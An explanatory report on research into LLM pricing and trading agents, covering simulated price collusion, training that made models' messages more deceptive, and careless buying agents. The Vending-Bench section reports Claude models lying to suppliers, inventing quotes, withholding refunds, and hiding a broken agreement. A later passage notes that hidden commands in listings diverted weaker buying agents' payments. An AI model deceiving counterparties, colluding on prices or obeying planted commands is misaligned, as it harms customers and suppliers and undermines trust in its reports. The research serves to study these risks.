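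The regulator's warning had little effect on prices once the chief executive had made the threat. The chief executive's message also said that management was tracking the average price of closed trades, so sellers had a reason to hold out for a high price even if they lost sales. The auction also removes the usual incentive to undercut, because with five buyers, five sellers and one lot each, a seller that already has a buyer can't sell more by charging less. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to messages and pressure than of whether a cartel would survive.

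Trade prices averaged $91.44 when all the sellers used GPT-4.1 and $88.63 when they all used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A mixed group averaged $89.37 but made the highest total profit of the three, so mixing models didn't clearly hurt the sellers.

High prices can persist after the pressure that caused them is removed. *Sticky Collusion* repeated the auction with GPT-6-Luna. After 20 rounds, the researchers withdrew the chief executive's demand in some copies of each market, and in others they also erased the sellers' memories and messages. The price stayed the same for the remaining ten rounds in every copy, because even sellers without memories could read the public record of past trades and match the prices in it.

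Companies may also improve their agents' instructions automatically. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model reviewed the results of two competing sellers and rewrote their shared instructions. After three rewrites, total profit had not changed significantly, but the sellers' prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level. The new instructions also worked in markets that the rewriting model hadn't seen. Real rivals would rarely share instructions unless they bought their agents from the same supplier.

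### A cartel or a pricing mistake?

Agents that charge high prices may be bad at setting prices rather than colluding. When Keppo and colleagues repeated their main test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged $2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price, compared with 22% for DeepSeek. But $2.31 is far above even the monopoly price, and two sellers that always charged it would have a profit index of only about 0.14, compared with DeepSeek's 0.90. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged too little, setting a price of $1.05, barely more than their costs.

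The difference matters because competition can correct a seller's mistake in setting its price too high. The seller loses customers to any rival with a better agent, whereas in a working cartel the rival expects to lose by cutting its price. In one of Bichler and colleagues' tests, a learning program set its price a step or two below a language model's high price and earned 71% of the profits. After about 200 periods, the language model stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell.

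Tran and Yu test directly for a cartel by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price once, and comparing how its rival behaves in the two versions. Even a seller that cares only about current profit responds to a price cut with one 29 to 44% as large, so they look for a larger response that also makes the original cut unprofitable. Q-learners met both conditions, responding with cuts 1.3 times as large as the forced one.

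Their most striking result comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model they trained by reinforcement learning against different opponents. The table shows the results of pairing each version with a copy of itself, using the first training run of each kind.

| Training opponent | Profit index | Response to a rival's 10% cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.69 | Ignores it |
| A copy of itself | 0.10 | Ignores it |
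| A seller that copies the model's last price | 0.96 | Ignores it |
| A seller that undercuts | 0.96 | Matches it in full |

The last two versions earn the same profits, but only the last one enforces a high price. The other learned not to cut prices because its training opponent always matched its cuts. It never learned to respond to cuts itself, so a rival could undercut it without being punished. Even when the training opponent undercut, only four of nine training runs produced an agent that punished price cuts, and small cuts were still profitable.

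Without special training, agents rarely punished rivals for cutting prices. Of nine models that Tran and Yu tested through prompts alone, only GPT-5.2 did, and its play resembled a cartel in two of eight sessions. Several others priced differently when only the scale of the numbers changed. When the researchers multiplied all prices and costs by ten, as if the market had changed currency, Qwen3-8B's price index fell from 1.86 to 0.98. A seller that understood the market would have kept the same index. Many agents also wrote about avoiding price wars but never started one when a rival cut its price, so what an agent writes is poor evidence of what it will do.

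Even for Q-learners, researchers disagree about whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) argues that it doesn't, although these programs remember enough to punish rivals. The disagreement is partly about how to test this. A seller that loses by cutting its price once might still gain from a cleverer series of price changes, in which case the threat of punishment wouldn't protect the high price.

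*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) offers evidence that some agents do more than make mistakes. Its sellers, mostly based on GPT-4, chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs, and total output set the price. When two of these agents competed, they produced less than the competitive amount, which raised the price to twice the competitive level according to the paper's main text, or three times according to its abstract. But they invested close to optimally, and they behaved competitively against programs that simply maximised their own current profit. A merely confused agent would probably have done badly at those tasks too. The researchers didn't test for punishment as Tran and Yu did, so they can't rule out that the agents had a habit of producing too little when the rival did the same.

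### Evidence from real markets

Almost everything known about pricing by language models comes from simulated markets. Keppo and colleagues mention two real uses, which they say are too recent to have produced much public data. Anthropic let Claude set prices in a small shop for Project Vend, and Delta Air Lines announced that it was using generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. Neither shows what happens when several such agents compete.

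The petrol stations remain the best evidence from a real market, but their software was not based on language models. Real sellers have limited stock, many products, and customers who don't compare every price. These complications could make it harder for agents to notice a price cut, but they could also make customers slower to switch sellers, so a cut would gain less. We can't tell from the simulations which effect is stronger.

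### What has been tried against it

The simplest remedy is to tell agents not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added such an instruction to two patient GPT-5-mini agents, and the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04. At that price, each seller would earn less than a tenth of its profit under normal competition, so no company would want to use it. A regulator would also struggle to check whether companies had included the instruction.

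*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested written rules in a different market, where pairs of agents could avoid competition by specialising in different goods. The researchers ran 90 simulations without any rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion and 90 with a system that monitored the market and imposed penalties from a published list. The ban also failed to make a reliable difference, but the penalties cut the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. Real regulators would find this harder, because they don't know every firm's costs and could punish sellers for specialising in what they do best.

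Regulators could instead control how the largest sellers behave. Deshpande and Jacobson found that prices returned to the competitive level when only the top few firms were required to maximise their current profit, given what the others had just done. But someone would have to verify that the firms were doing this as the market changed, and firms could justify a high price with inflated cost estimates.

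Another approach is to limit the information agents get about rivals. The US Justice Department took this approach against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, by targeting the exchange of information between competitors. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent had no access to the other's past prices, which supports this approach. But buyers also use public prices to find the best offer. Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data while keeping current prices visible to shoppers, though they don't claim this would guarantee competition.

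New competitors are more likely to lower prices if they behave differently from the existing ones. Keppo and colleagues suggest that policymakers encourage rival companies to use different kinds of pricing algorithm, because the language model in their study never settled on a stable high price with a Q-learner. The newcomers in *Sticky Collusion* were copies of the existing agents, and they raised prices. If most companies rent their pricing agents from the same few developers, a market could have many sellers but none that undercuts the rest.

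## Whether competition makes AI agents less honest or less careful

An agent that sells a product can win customers without cutting the price, either by describing the product well or by lying about it. Some researchers have trained models to win customers and then checked whether the models had become less truthful. Others have told already trained models to make money and observed what they did. The difference matters to a company that uses such agents, because it can quickly rewrite an instruction but can't easily remove a behavior that a model learned in training.

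### Training a model to win approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, political campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, read both and chose one. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. In one version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Throughout, the researchers instructed the models to stay true to the source.

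El and Zou tested each trained model on 1,024 new products, politicians or articles, comparing its messages with those of the untrained model. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the sales pitches for deceptive claims and the other messages for figures that weren't in the source. These are the results when the training included the comments:

| Task and model | Win rate above 50%, in points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
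|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou's abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two results come from different versions of the training. The 14% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27, which could easily be due to chance. The number of Qwen's social media posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. But Llama's posts became more popular while containing fewer invented figures.

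The flagged messages also account for little of the models' success. Qwen's extra posts with invented figures made up about 3% of all its posts. Even if each had turned a loss into a win, they would have added only about 3 points to its win rate, which rose by 7.5. In sales, Llama gained 5.9 points while its share of deceptive pitches rose by 0.3 points. The checks could have missed other kinds of untruth, but the models seem to have gained mostly by writing more appealing messages. If so, a developer could discard the winning messages that were dishonest before training and lose few sales.

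The danger is that the audience can't check the claims. The simulated customers read only the pitches, so they couldn't know that a watch case advertised as silicone had no material listed in its description. Suppose that 10% of a model's pitches contain an invented detail, and that such a pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. If the model writes two pitches at random and a customer picks one, the chosen pitch contains an invented detail 11.8% of the time. After ten rounds of learning to match the chosen pitches, the model would invent details in about 43% of its pitches, even though nobody had asked it to lie.

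The same training would make the model more honest if enough customers checked its claims. If more than one in six customers always spotted and rejected the invented detail, and the rest still preferred the false pitch 60% of the time, that pitch would lose more often than it won.

El and Zou also asked 38 people to choose between pitches Llama wrote before and after training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56%), close to its success rate with simulated customers. This shows that training made the pitches more appealing to people, but it doesn't show that people preferred the false ones.

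The effect on honesty depended on the audience. The simulated customers had short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, deceptive sales pitches still increased, by 18% on average. The rate of invented figures in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts fell slightly.

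The experiment is also probably not about competition between firms, because both pitches in each training pair came from the same model. A monopolist that tested two drafts of an advertisement on its customers could train its model in the same way. OpenAI trained its flattering GPT-4o update in a similar way, partly on users' approval. Competition may make companies more eager to train for approval, but El and Zou didn't test that. Their models were small even by the standards of 2025, so the experiment needs repeating with the larger models that companies used in 2026.

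### Buying agents in a hurry

Sellers have less reason to lie if buyers' agents compare offers carefully. To test whether agents do this, Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). Some agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors for invented customers, and others replied on behalf of the businesses. A customer who wanted crispy flautas and live music gained nothing from a restaurant that offered only one of them.

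The buying agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate, hiring the first contractor to make an offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. At those rates, a contractor that makes $100 on each job would earn about $13 per request on average if it usually replied third, and $60 if it replied first. Replying first would still earn it more even if the extra speed cut its profit per job to $23. Competition then pushes the contractor to spend money on speed that it could have spent on better work. It also gives the contractor's agent a reason to make an offer before checking that the job is possible.

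This doesn't show that the agents would have rejected a better offer that arrived later. In a related test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list, the three businesses were identical. If the offers in this test were identical too, taking the first one left the customer no worse off.

The clearer sign of carelessness is that customers did worse when their agents had more choice. In a market with 300 restaurants, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to 100. Customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that a longer list led agents to contact less suitable businesses, whose early offers they then accepted.

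When the search gave agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. An agent can easily ask several restaurants about prices and parking, while few people would phone them all. Competition between sellers can therefore work very well for a buyer whose agent considers the right sellers. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in the test with longer lists, so newer agents may compare offers more thoroughly.

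### Agents told to make money

Tests of 2026 models provide more evidence on how agents behave when told simply to maximise profit. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, tests new models on a simulated vending machine business. An agent runs the business for a simulated year and has to deal with suppliers that may try to exploit it (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In a version called Arena, each agent has its own machine and can undercut its rivals or make deals with them (AI Engineer, 2026).

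Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, told a supplier that it was a loyal customer and bought from nobody else, when it had been ordering from the supplier's competitors. Claude World reports that the lie got it a 40% discount. Inc. reports that the model also offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to send it.

Later Claude models behaved very differently from each other. Opus 4.7 also lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to a post by Sam Altman relayed in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). In May, Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported no deception by that model. In June, Claude Fable 5 invented a rival's lower quote to bargain with a supplier, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

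Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then faced GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier quotes and broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke one agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention the breach for a week, while Kimi K3 lost business to cheaper rivals.

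Many of the broken agreements were pacts to keep prices high, so breaking them was dishonest towards rivals but good for customers. The lies to suppliers and the unpaid refunds are better evidence of harm.

Dishonesty didn't reliably help agents win either. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deceiving anyone, although Altman had an obvious interest in advertising this. Opus 4.8 was also honest, but it lost to both and sent money to fraudulent suppliers. General skill at running a business seems to matter more than willingness to lie.

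The simulation also leaves out most of the discipline real customers provide. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, sales depend on the day, season, weather and price. If a cheated customer is as likely to return as any other, keeping the $3.50 is pure profit. A real customer might never come back, and in Klein and Leffler's model that threat keeps sellers honest.

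Rivals may make agents behave worse, but agents can be dishonest without them. Claude World describes Opus 4.6's lies to suppliers separately from its conduct in Arena, so it probably lied without any rivals too. Comparing the number of lies per run with and without rivals would show whether rivals make a difference. Opus 4.8 behaved differently from the models before and after it, even though all of them faced competition in Arena, which suggests that a model's training matters a great deal.

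An agent may also lie more freely because it recognises that it is in a simulation. The philosopher Henry Shevlin told Sky News, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), that models understand when they are in training or being tested. He thinks the models people normally use are less likely to deceive them. Five days before Andon Labs published the Arena results, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has shown that models distinguish simulations from real business as reliably as people distinguish video games from life. An agent that mistook a real supplier for a simulated one could cause actual harm.

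### Reputation, guarantees and better-informed buyers

Companies that run online marketplaces usually can't retrain the agents that trade there, but they can change how much agents gain or lose by being dishonest. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) points out that most earlier research either diagnoses agents' dishonesty or tries to change the model, and neglects these incentives.

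Reputation helped only a little in the hardest case, where customers can't judge what they need. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) describes a market for credence goods, such as an appendix operation, which a patient can't evaluate even afterwards. Agents based on GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, played both the experts and the customers. Fraud was widespread even when they traded repeatedly, because the customers focused mostly on prices. It fell slightly when customers could remember how each expert had treated them.

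The researchers also tried verifiability, which lets customers see which treatment they received, so an expert can't charge for one it didn't provide. In theory, this should help because customers can tell from the prices which experts have no reason to recommend the wrong treatment. Suppose a small repair costs a garage $20 and a large one $60. If it charges $40 and $80, it earns $20 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong repair. If it charges $30 and $90, it earns $10 on a small repair and $30 on a large one, so it has a reason to recommend large repairs to every customer. A careful customer would prefer the first garage. But verifiability was at best neutral. The GPT-5.1 experts didn't use their prices to show that they could be trusted, and the customers didn't look for such prices.

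Telling the experts to care about their customers made them more honest but didn't improve their prices. Companies could easily add this instruction, but those with the most to gain from fraud would be the least likely to do so. In earlier one-shot experiments with people, buyers and sellers cooperated much more successfully than these agents did.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compares markets that had only reputation with markets that also had warrants, which are guarantees attached to sellers' claims. Sellers faced pressure from higher platform fees, debt or a price war, which is the pressure most closely related to competition. With reputation alone, sellers deceived buyers about as often under each kind of pressure. Warrants reduced deception almost to zero under fees and debt. In a price war, deception was about as common with warrants as without them, although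 warrants still left both buyers and sellers better off.

One possible explanation is that a fee or a debt costs a seller the same whether it lies or not, while a price war makes honesty less profitable. Suppose a lie earns $30 per sale but has a 20% chance of being caught and penalized $100, for an average profit of $10. If an honest sale earns $15, the seller does better by telling the truth, and a $5 fee on both kinds of sale doesn't change that. But if a price war cuts the honest profit to $5 and the lie still earns $30, the seller does better by lying. The penalty or the chance of detection would have to rise as competition increased. With a $100 penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 25% in this example.

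Capable buying agents also protect customers from dishonest sellers. Bansal and colleagues wrote false advertisements for some businesses in their market, including invented restaurant awards and customer reviews. These barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, while smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20B paid the dishonest businesses more often. Hidden commands to choose a particular business often diverted all of the weaker models' payments. Customers with cheap agents would therefore suffer most from fraud, and sellers would keep lying as long as there were enough such customers.

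In Bansal and colleagues' study, the better buyers could spot suspicious text, but an expert's false recommendation may look just like an honest one. An operator can protect all buyers from invented awards by checking each advertisement against a public list before displaying it. Checking whether a garage recommended unnecessary repairs requires an audit by another expert, which costs far more.

Reputation and penalties also depend on the seller keeping the same identity. In Magentic Marketplace, an agent registers by giving a name and its own description of its service. If a lie earns a seller $20 but loses it $50 in future sales, the seller does better by being honest, unless it can return under a new name for $5. Verified identity would prevent this, but Bansal and colleagues didn't test it, and their market had no repeat customers who could remember which sellers had cheated them.
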